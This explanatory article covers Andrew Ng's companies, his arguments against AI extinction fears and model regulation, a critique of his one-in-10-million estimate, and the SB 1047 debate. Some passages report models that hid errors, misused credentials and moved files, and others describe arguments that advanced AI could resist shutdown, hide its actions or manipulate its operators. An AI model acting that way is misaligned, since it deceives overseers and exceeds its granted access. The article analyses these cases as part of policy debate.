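# Andrew Ng's companies and his case against regulating AI models

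## Andrew Ng's three companies and the audience they reach

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist and entrepreneur in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. He founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, the venture studio AI Fund and the software company LandingAI, and he writes a weekly letter for DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch. He is also a prominent opponent of laws that would put safety duties on the makers of AI models. Ng argues that fears of human extinction from AI are overblown, that the law should regulate how AI is used rather than the models themselves, and that regulating models would harm open-source AI.

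People in the field listen to Ng partly because he taught so many of them. He joined the Stanford faculty in 2002, later directed its AI laboratory and still teaches there as an adjunct professor. In 2011 his online machine-learning course drew more than 100,000 students, and the next year he and his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller founded the online-course company Coursera. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project, from 2011 to 2012, and as chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu from 2014 to 2017. At Baidu he led an AI team of 1,300 people, according to *Dr. Andrew Ng*, a profile by NACD, the US association of corporate directors.

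### DeepLearning.AI

Ng started DeepLearning.AI in June 2017, two months after he left Baidu, and he still leads it. The company makes online courses about AI. According to *Courses*, a page on Ng's personal site, it offers over 150 programs, from one-hour short courses to professional certificates. DeepLearning.AI builds them with technology companies, which often teach their own products. In one short course, LangChain's chief executive shows developers how to build AI agents with the company's software.

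DeepLearning.AI makes its money from learners and their employers. In 2025 it introduced DeepLearning.AI Pro, a membership that combines courses, certificates and hands-on projects in one subscription. Only paying members can use the quizzes and projects in its short courses. The company also sells training to businesses and holds a developer conference, AI Dev. The San Francisco conference on April 28–29, 2026 focused on the future of software engineering.

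By 2023 about 8 million people had taken Ng's courses on DeepLearning.AI and Coursera combined. Newer figures differ. DeepLearning.AI's page for corporate customers, *For Business*, gives "over 10 million people", as does a banner above Ng's launch letter, *Introducing DeepLearning.AI Pro*, while Ng's personal site still gives "more than seven million". Ten million is probably the most recent. All of these are running totals from Ng's own businesses, and they presumably include people who only watched a few lectures in 2012. The annual figure is a better guide to the active audience. In its year-end message, *Thank You for Learning With Us This Year* (2025), DeepLearning.AI reported that more than 1.2 million learners enrolled during 2025, over 300,000 of them in a single course on writing prompts for ChatGPT.

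Ng founded LearnVector, his second education company, in 2026 and runs it as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m*, describes the plan as AI agents that tutor people one-on-one and drill with them until they can prove they have mastered a skill. Axios' *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026) reported that Coursera, whose board Ng chairs, invested $100 million for roughly a third of the company, which implies a valuation of about $300 million. According to LearnVector's *A new AI company from Andrew Ng*, the company will have products to show by early 2027.

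### AI Fund

An ordinary venture capital fund raises money from investors and buys minority stakes in existing start-ups. It may advise them, but mostly it waits for a few to grow large enough to sell or to list on a stock exchange. A venture studio begins earlier, often before a company exists. AI Fund's *Co-founding companies together from idea to Impact* describes how a small team of business and technical people first tests whether an idea is worth pursuing. If it is, the studio finds co-founders, supplies the first money and helps build the company. The *AI Fund* page on Ng's personal site describes the studio as "a minor co-founder". Because a studio puts in labour as well as cash and takes its shares when they are cheapest, it can back fewer companies than a fund of the same size and depends more on the success of each.

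Ng has been managing general partner of AI Fund since January 2018, when it began with $175 million. AI Fund (2025) announced a second fund of about $190 million in May 2025. The studio now reports over $370 million in total backing from investors including the venture firms Sequoia Capital and NEA, the Japanese media group Nikkei and the power company AES. A third-party directory, F4 Fund, also lists a February 2026 filing for a $100 million growth fund, through which the studio would invest in older companies. That listing is weak evidence that the money has been raised.

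Most of the companies apply AI to a trade or service. Kira Learning makes AI-related courses and tools for schools, and Ng also mentions the company in his writing on extinction. Jivi, AI Fund's first investment in India, uses AI for diagnoses, treatment recommendations and administrative work in health care. Workhelix, whose launch AI Fund announced on its site, helps companies plan their use of generative AI.

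### LandingAI

LandingAI, also founded in 2017, first sold manufacturers computer vision software, which learns from pictures to spot defects such as a scratched part or a bad weld on a production line. The investment firm McRock Capital led its $57 million funding round in November 2021. LandingAI also lists AI Fund, Snowflake, Intel Capital and Samsung's Catalyst Fund as investors, so Ng has an interest in the company both as its founder and through AI Fund, his studio.

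LandingAI's main product today is Agentic Document Extraction, which turns business documents, such as long PDFs full of tables and merged cells, into structured text that other software can use. Customers use it through an API, which lets one program call another. The company's headline result is on DocVQA, a standard set of questions about images of documents. LandingAI reports 99.16% correct answers using only the extracted text, without the original images. It targets buyers in finance, health care, insurance and compliance.

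Ng was chief executive of LandingAI until August 2024 and has been executive chairman since. According to LandingAI's *Andrew Ng*, he still leads the document product's technical direction. Dan Maloney, who joined as chief operating officer in 2022, now runs the company. LandingAI's *Dan Maloney* credits him with expanding the company from manufacturing into documents.

### Models, open weights and fine-tuning

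The dispute over regulation concerns AI models, which companies like these build on. An AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or images as numbers and puts out numbers, which software turns back into, say, the next word of a reply. What the function does depends on its parameters, or weights, which are set by training. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) reported that Amazon's model Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, costs far more than most start-ups can pay, so they build on somebody else's.

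Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and charge for access. Customers send requests and get replies, and the developer can raise the price, cut off a customer or watch for misuse. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Such a model is usually called open-weight. Ng generally says "open source", though in stricter usage that term also requires the code and information about the training data. When it announced Ergo on December 1, 2026, Amazon (2026) gave the commercial reason for wanting an open-weight model: customers can run it on their own hardware or customize it with their own data. But the developer loses control, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

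Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights to change what the model does. It uses far fewer examples than the original training, so it costs much less. A hospital could fine-tune an open-weight model on its own records until the model writes discharge notes in the hospital's style. The same procedure can also remove the developer's training to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the legal argument is about who should be responsible for a model after a stranger has altered it.

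Open-weight models trail closed ones on some tests but not on others. On tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, Ergo scored 65.4%, the best of the open-weight models that Amazon tried, while Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. In Amazon's comparison on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3%, so the open model can already be the better choice for a start-up that writes software.

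### The Batch

DeepLearning.AI publishes The Batch, a weekly email newsletter. By the spring of 2026 the archive, *The Batch Newsletter*, held 361 issues, close to seven years' worth. An issue opens with a letter from Ng that begins "Dear friends" and ends with his first name, followed by news stories about new models, research papers, business and policy. The stories are mostly explanatory, but each ends with a short comment labeled "We're thinking", where the editors give their opinion.

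Policy is a minor part of the letters. The fifteen at the top of the archive run from December 2025 to early spring 2026. Judging by their opening lines, three deal with politics: one on opposition to data centers, one on US policies that drive allies away from American AI, and one on what Ng calls "the anti-AI coalition". Another three announce a course or tool from Ng's own team, and most of the rest are about jobs, skills and building software. Ng has also devoted a letter, *How to Liberate Data From Large, Complex PDFs*, to LandingAI's Agentic Document Extraction. It opened an issue in the usual form of a note to friends and recommended the product to developers. DeepLearning.AI has a short course on the same product, taught by two LandingAI employees, that includes a lesson on running it on Amazon's cloud.

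Ng's 2023 Halloween letter in The Batch, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, shows how he argues policy in this format. He writes that he sought out people who worry about extinction and found their scenarios vague. He reports that such talk had made high-school students on Kira Learning's courses apprehensive about AI, and he discloses that Kira is an AI Fund company. He then warns that lobbyists for large companies want governments to license large models, which he says would impede open source. He asks little of readers, writing, "I hope all of us can keep promoting a positive view of AI." In a postscript, he offers the LangChain course. In 2024 Ng went further and used the letters to rally readers against California's SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill.

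Ng makes the same case through other outlets. AI Fund's site publishes his written statement to a US Senate forum on AI alongside posts about fund closings and corporate partnerships. In September 2026, he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

The newsletter's archive page gives no subscriber count. The learner totals are a poor substitute, because many people who took a course never open the newsletter and some who read it disagree with it. Even a reliable subscriber count would measure only reach. Showing that The Batch had changed a law would require evidence from government, such as letters that a legislator's office received or reasons that a governor gave. It would also require separating Ng's influence from that of the large companies, investors and academics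 who often lobby on the same bills.

### Ng's financial interests

AI law could help or hurt several of Ng's businesses. AI Fund's start-ups mostly make applications, and LandingAI's product prepares text for language models to read. If a law made it riskier to release models, these companies could face higher prices and have fewer models to choose from, especially if developers stopped publishing weights. Rules on particular uses of AI would affect them more directly. For example, a law on medical AI would apply to a company like Jivi. Ng also advises businesses on AI strategy through AI Aspire, which he has managed since July 2025.

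The education companies, DeepLearning.AI, Coursera and LearnVector, have a different stake. They do better when people decide that AI is worth learning, and worse if fear of the technology or of mass unemployment discourages them. On LearnVector's home page, Ng writes that he believes "the opposite" of the conventional wisdom that AI will replace people.

Ng's largest corporate connection is to Amazon, whose board he joined in April 2024. He sits on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee. Shareholders elected all eleven nominees, including Ng, at the annual meeting in May 2026, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Amazon has stock ownership guidelines for its directors, so he also has a personal financial interest in the company.

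Amazon in turn is one of the biggest investors in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, put Amazon's stake at 14.6% when Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and its nonvoting shares were worth about $161 billion at the offering price. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and Amazon resells Claude to its cloud customers for a fee.

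The Amazon seat therefore gives Ng an interest in both camps. Amazon profits when Anthropic's closed models do well, and since the release of Ergo it has also had its own open-weight model to promote. Ng has criticized Anthropic despite this connection. In a 2026 letter in favour of open platforms, he described both the company and the US government as powers that restrict what others can do with frontier models.

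## Why Ng thinks extinction fears are overblown, and what critics answer

Ng dismissed fears of dangerous AI years before ChatGPT. While he was chief scientist at Baidu, he told a San Francisco conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He did not object to committees studying the question, but he did not want to sit on one.

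Ng had explained the comparison in a February 2015 interview, republished as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said some AI might "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on more paired English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

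This argument was about timing. Ng granted that the danger might become real, so the comparison depends on his guess that it was centuries away. Since 2023 he has relied more on a different argument, that nobody has shown him a plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

### "It could happen"

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed several of the techniques behind today's language models, were among those who signed it. Ng replied in a letter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), that he respected both men but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He wrote that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", and promised to talk to people who saw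 the danger and report back.

Hinton was one of them. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, he and Ng discussed the need for a consensus among AI researchers like the one among climate scientists. Without it, Hinton said, others can pick whichever expert suits their agenda. The two also discussed whether language models understand what they are saying, and Hinton believes they do.

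Ng reported his findings on October 25, 2023, in the Halloween issue of The Batch. The people he had consulted worried that a bad actor would use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system would inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species. Ng wrote that their arguments "boil down to 'it could happen.'" He said he could not prove that it wouldn't, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

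Ng is right that people who predict a disaster should explain how it would happen. But the aliens are a poor comparison, because nobody has evidence that hostile aliens exist, while several companies are openly trying to build AI that outperforms people. People can also foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Ng could fairly answer that the beginner can rely on centuries of recorded games, and that there is no such record for AI more capable than humans.

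### The estimate of one in 10 million

In December 2023 Ng took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he tried to make the discussion more concrete with a Fermi estimate of how likely an AI is to "take over" and cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A Fermi estimate is a rough figure that one gets by splitting a question into steps, guessing a number for each and multiplying.

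His scenario has three steps. First, a leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. For example, someone asks it to cut carbon emissions and it decides that killing people is the best way. Other leading AI systems then fail to raise the alarm or stop it. Finally, the rogue system gets the means to kill everyone, perhaps by gaining access to nuclear weapons or manipulating people into using them. The last column below uses a second set of inputs to show how much the answer depends on them.

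| Step | Ng's figure | Ng's reason | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading system goes rogue with a lethal goal | under 0.1% | Today's systems know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm | 10% |
| Other systems fail to stop it | under 1% | Companies, universities and others are getting better at identifying AI risks | 50% |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | under 1% | Safeguards surround nuclear weapons and similar tools | 10% |
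| All three | 1 in 10 million | | 1 in 200 |

Ng multiplied 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 to get 0.0000001. At that rate, he wrote, one would expect this cause to end humanity in about a billion years.

He called the calculation "hypothetical", meant to illustrate the method and not to give a definitive answer. He also admitted to "debatable assumptions", such as that an AI that wiped out humanity would be one of the top systems. He wanted government agencies and academics to do the exercise properly. Still, he wrote that he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

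### Problems with the estimate

Multiplying the three numbers gives the right answer only if each one takes the earlier steps as given. In symbols, where A, B and C are the three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The third number must therefore be the chance that an AI obtains the means to kill everyone, given that it has already gone rogue and no other system has stopped it. Such an AI would probably be unusually capable, which would also help it break through safeguards or persuade people to act for it. Ng bases the third figure on the existence of safeguards, but he does not account for this greater ability to get around them.

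Suppose, for example, that one rogue system in 100 is capable enough to both evade the others and acquire the weapons, and that the other 99 fail at both. Each of the last two steps still has a 1% chance, as in Ng's table, but they always occur together, so the chance of both is 1% rather than 0.01%. The total rises to 1 in 100,000, 100 times Ng's answer.

The first figure also requires more reliability than it appears to, because it covers every leading system built over a century. If developers release ten a year, that makes 1,000 systems. To keep the overall chance at 0.1%, each could have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue in this way. Nothing in the statement supports that level of reliability.

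In 2026, Constantin reported Ng's odds of AI causing human extinction as one in 10 million, but Ng's calculation covers only one way that might happen. It leaves out several AI systems acting together, a person deliberately directing an AI to kill, and people gradually handing over control until they can no longer take it back. The chances of these have to be added to his estimate.

The calculation's biggest weakness is its inputs. Nobody has data that would settle whether the first number should be 0.1% or 10%. The inputs in the table's last column give a risk of 1 in 200, which is 50,000 times Ng's figure. Even a reader who gives Ng's inputs a weight of 99% and the alternative ones 1% should put the risk at about 1 in 20,000, roughly 500 times his figure.

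None of this shows that 1 in 200 is the right answer. Ng's exercise is useful because both sides have to say which step they disagree about. The more careful study he asked for is still under way. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

### Small probabilities

Many scientists put the risk of extinction from AI far higher than Ng does, and he has a psychological explanation. In the Senate statement he cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Someone asked about the chance of a tsunami in California pictures one, and so tends to overestimate it. Ng argues that if a catastrophe has a 0.0001% chance, a person asked to estimate it will probably give a higher figure. He concludes that averaging people's opinions is a bad way to measure the risk from AI.

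The bias may well exist, but it can explain the high estimates only if the true probability is tiny, which is the point in dispute. Ng's own method can also produce estimates that are too low. Each extra step makes the product smaller, so a person who divides an event into ten steps and gives each a 50% chance arrives at about 1 in 1,000. With enough steps, almost any event looks unlikely unless the estimator judges how likely each step is given that the earlier steps have happened.

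### Bioweapons

Ng takes deliberate misuse more seriously than a rogue AI. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), a letter he wrote the week after the forum, he named misuse as the main doomsday risk that deserves more study. But he doubted that AI would make a biological attack much easier. He told the senators that ChatGPT can tell people how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think that the laboratory work and the many steps involved make a bioweapon hard to produce even with AI.

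He supported this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much speeding up one part of a task speeds up the whole. If planning takes 10% of the effort and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 90% remains, so the whole job goes at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. If AI could instead speed up 90% of the work, the job could go up to ten times as fast. Ng wrote that he had seen no evidence of a large effect on the entire process.

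The law also measures effort, but a novice's main problem may be the lack of a crucial technique. Without it, they will fail however long they work, and a tool that supplies it can let them succeed while saving very little time. Ng partly recognized this. He suspected that if AI did help an attacker dramatically, it might be by exposing specialized procedures that were not publicly known, and he thought there would then be a case for removing such material from training data.

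By 2025 developers were less sure that the help would be marginal. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a major scientific review, developers released some models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. This is much weaker than demonstrating that the models give such help, but it shows that the companies with the best access to the models were unwilling to rely on Ng's assumption.

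Ng also argued that there would be an early warning, because rich pharmaceutical companies would be using AI to produce many cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist could use it to design dangerous organisms. But that warning could come late, since a drug has to be safe and pass years of trials before it counts as a cure, while a weapon doesn't have to do either. Ng's position is stronger on extinction itself, because even a terrible engineered epidemic would probably leave survivors.

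### The harm that fear does

Ng believes that talk of extinction is already doing harm. He wrote about apprehensive high-school students in his Halloween letter, and he told the Senate that some students stay out of AI because they don't want to contribute to human extinction. He calls this a loss for them and for society.

Ng also argued that Congress and the White House have limited time for AI and may spend it on sensational risks instead of products that are already hurting people. In the June 2023 letter he wrote, for example, that regulators working to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself are not working on data privacy, transparency or antitrust. People with no stake in Ng's companies make similar complaints. Ng quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who lists discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation among the harms that doom talk obscures. The science writer Philip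 Ball also criticizes the focus on doom in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

The evidence for both harms is thin. Ng reports what students have said but gives no numbers. DeepLearning.AI's 1.2 million enrolments in 2025 suggest that demand is healthy, although that figure leaves out anyone who stayed away. On distraction, he doesn't identify a privacy or antitrust bill that failed because legislators were focused on extinction. If he is right about either harm, that is a good reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

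### The case for a much higher risk

People who worry about extinction argue that humans dominate other species mainly because they are more intelligent, and that companies are now trying to build systems more intelligent than humans. They say nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will keep to the goals its makers intended. Whatever its goal, gaining resources and preventing people from switching it off would usually help it succeed. It could therefore become dangerous without hating humanity, and competition gives companies a reason to release it before they understand it.

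Hinton made an argument in 2023 that bears on Ng's third step. He told a conference that language models have learned how to manipulate people from novels and Machiavelli, so even without direct access to weapons, "they can certainly get us to pull levers" (Fortune, 2023). Ng did mention manipulation in his estimate, but the only reason he gave for a figure below 1% was the safeguards around dangerous tools. If Hinton is right, a model could manipulate the people who operate those safeguards.

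Hinton has put the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades, according to Fortune (2026). The lower figure is a million times Ng's estimate. Nate Soares, co-author of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, estimates more than 50% within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026). Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim told Fortune only that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more would be a guess. These are the views of prominent individuals, some of them prominent because of their warnings, so they are weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher believes. So is a claim Ng relayed in June 2023 that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community does not share the fear.

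Changes of mind may be more informative than the numbers. The safety researcher Paul Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He added that most people could die, though that would not necessarily mean extinction.

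Bengio chairs the review that BISI summarized, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems have become better at operating autonomously and the risk of losing control of them remains. This cautious finding does not support a particular percentage. Bengio himself favors drastic precautions, and in October 2025 he and Hinton signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

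Ng's best reply is that Hinton's 10% is a guess, even if a famous scientist made it. It does not come from a published argument that others could check step by step, so by the standard Ng set for the Senate it deserves no special weight. Ng would add that AI can also reduce other dangers, for example by speeding up the response to a pandemic, so holding it back could lead to deaths too.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats 10% as a measurement, but it gives much less support to Ng's own number. Putting the risk at 1 in 10 million means being 99.99999% sure that this disaster won't happen within a century, and uncertainty about how future AI will behave can't justify that much confidence.

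### Whether models obey by default

The smallest number in Ng's estimate, the 0.1% chance that a system goes rogue, rests on his belief that AI already knows to obey the law. He had tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers can give the model functions, which are actions it can trigger in other software. Ng gave it a pretend function that would start a global nuclear war, asked it to reduce carbon emissions and told it that humans were the biggest cause of them. He rephrased the prompt many times, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

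The experiment is evidence against the crudest version of the fear, in which a machine takes an instruction literally and kills everyone. But the right choice was obvious, and any model trained to refuse harmful requests should have made it. An AI agent that works for hours with real passwords and files has to make less obvious choices, often with no one watching.

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures involve agents and models in situations more like that. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) describes unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online during training and evaluation. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company rated two of the new incidents "critical"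 and did not discover or disclose them until months later.

No model in these accounts tried to kill anyone, and misusing a password is very far from exterminating humanity. Some of the cases also came up in testing, where developers hope to find such problems. Without knowing how many tasks the models completed normally, it's impossible to calculate how often such cases occur. So the disclosures don't provide a new figure to replace 0.1%.

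They do weaken Ng's reason for the figure. A model can learn what people want and still act against it, so knowing the rules is not enough to make a system safe. The delays also matter for his second step, which relied on others spotting a rogue system in time. An attempt to seize weapons would presumably attract more notice than a data breach, but a capable system would also have more reason to hide it.

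### What Ng said in 2026

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). His post reached 150 million views, according to Constantin. Nine days later, in the Bloomberg TV interview where he dismissed such warnings as science fiction, Ng also accused the industry of stoking them to gain publicity and shape regulation. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also rejected the warnings that month.

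Ng promised in June 2023 to keep an open mind about extinction, but he had made up his mind by that Halloween, and his view hardly changed over the next three years as AI became much more capable. Even the phrase was old, since The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), a repost of a letter he apparently wrote in 2024, describes takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction". In Constantin's account of the interview, Ng offered no new estimate to replace the one he had called hypothetical, and no response to the incidents at OpenAI.

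His view of jobs did change. In 2015 he considered unemployment a bigger worry than evil machines, and the next year he suggested that governments might pay displaced workers to study. In June 2023 he said he was still more worried about job displacement than the investor Marc Andreessen was, though he largely praised Andreessen's defense of AI. On May 8, 2026, he opened his letter in The Batch with "There will be no AI jobpocalypse" and wrote that stories of mass unemployment were "stoking unnecessary fear".

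## SB 1047 and whether law should govern AI models or their uses

Ng accepts that some AI products are dangerous and need regulation. His most forceful case against regulating the underlying models came in 2024, when he campaigned against California's SB 1047.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

In a mid-2024 letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng explained his principle by distinguishing a technology, which people can use in many ways, from an application, which somebody builds with it for a particular purpose. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine and a guided bomb are applications that may all contain the same motor. A regulator can test whether a blender is safe or ban a type of bomb, but can't do either by examining the motor. Ng wrote that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be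 useful.

Ng's idea that safety is a property of applications comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that can't do bad things. An email that asks an employee to open an attachment may be routine or the start of a fraud, and the model that drafts it often lacks the context needed to distinguish the two.

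Ng would regulate software that decides who gets a loan and medical devices that use AI. He also wants transparency from services with many users. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), he praised federal action against fake product reviews and a US Senate bill that would let victims of deepfake pornography sue.

Some of his other proposals fit the principle less neatly. He would welcome standard watermarks for AI-generated content, which developers often build into the model or the service that runs it. He has also suggested removing dangerous biological procedures from training data, which would change the model itself.

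### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model took on the same duties as its developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill also put duties on operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that minimum size would need about 11 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. In August 2024 no existing model had reached the $100 million threshold, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

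The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; similar losses from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it protected whistleblowers.

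### Liability for other people's misuse

Ng's main complaint in the blender letter was that developers could be liable if somebody else used their model to do enormous damage. He wrote that no developer can rule out such misuse, because users can trick closed models into giving harmful answers and can fine-tune open ones to remove their safeguards.

The June 5 draft of California's SB 1047 gave Ng some reason to worry. Developers had to consider whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning it could make a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. But the draft required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as not meaning full or practical certainty. A developer could also comply by having safeguards that prevented an unreasonable risk, and a stranger's misuse of the model did not by itself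 put the developer in breach.

The final text dropped the hazardous-capability test. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. These changes only partly answered Ng's objection, because a developer who carelessly released a dangerous model could still have to pay for what others did with it. The risk was greatest for open models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous open model.

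Wiener replied to similar complaints from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He pointed out that anyone harmed by a model, large or small, could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. He wrote that SB 1047 would let only the attorney general sue, and only after a catastrophe.

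The first point is a good answer to the motor analogy, because manufacturers of motors are also liable if they are careless. The second was wrong at the time. The draft that the California Legislature published two days later allowed civil penalties for a violation that harmed nobody. In August, lawmakers limited the main penalties to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could then cost up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

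### Perjury

In a second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng warned that developers could face jail. The July 3 draft did require a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and the certificate had to describe the harms the model might reasonably cause. Ng asked how a team could swear to this when leading researchers disagree about what those harms are.

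Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake or a bad prediction would not qualify. He was right about the law, and Ng partly conceded this by suggesting that developers rely on expert advice to show that they did not intend to lie. A prosecutor could still have threatened a charge that was unlikely to succeed.

The August amendments fully met this objection. They replaced the certificate with a statement of compliance to the attorney general and left only civil liability for lying in it. Ng agreed in TIME that removing criminal perjury had made the bill "less bad".

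### "Reasonable" safeguards

Ng also feared that a jury might decide years later that precautions that had seemed reasonable when the developer took them were not. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. They also listed what a court should consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols.

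This made the duty more predictable, but frontier AI had few settled practices that a court could use for comparison. The vagueness was partly deliberate. In a Fortune article that Wiener's office helped to place, Bengio (2024) praised the bill for letting developers assess their own risks instead of prescribing methods. A more precise law would have given Ng the certainty he wanted, but it would also have locked developers into the safety methods of 2024.

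Ng was right that the bill's text was hard to follow, and even the final version contained what looks like a drafting error. The bill extended developers' duties to modified copies of their models. Read literally, its definition covered a copy fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount of computing only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. That would exclude cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards, one of the main things the bill was supposed to address.

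### The Frontier Model Division

The July draft would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office under a five-member board appointed by the governor and legislative leaders. Ng objected that this unelected body could dictate standards, charge developers fees and change the amount of fine-tuning that brought a model under the law. He also thought it would be an attractive target for lobbyists.

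His point about fine-tuning was correct. The July draft set a minimum cost of $100 million for training a new model but none for fine-tuning an existing one. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, reaching the initial fine-tuning threshold would have cost about $30 million, far more than a small team could afford. But the Division could have lowered that threshold from 2027, and falling computing prices would have made it cheaper to reach.

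The final bill removed the Division and its fees and added the $10 million minimum. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which could approve a state agency's regulations. Board members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. They were still unelected, like most regulators, but they could no longer bring small projects under the law by changing a numerical threshold. In July, Ng told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that the changes had not addressed his concerns, but by the end of August they had addressed several of them.

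### Dangers that arise before there is a product

The amendments could not satisfy Ng completely, because SB 1047 still regulated models. Critics of his principle argue that some dangers appear before anyone has built an application. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli call these "upstream" risks, such as a model's ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety concerns a particular setting, such as the roads and speed limits a self-driving car will encounter.

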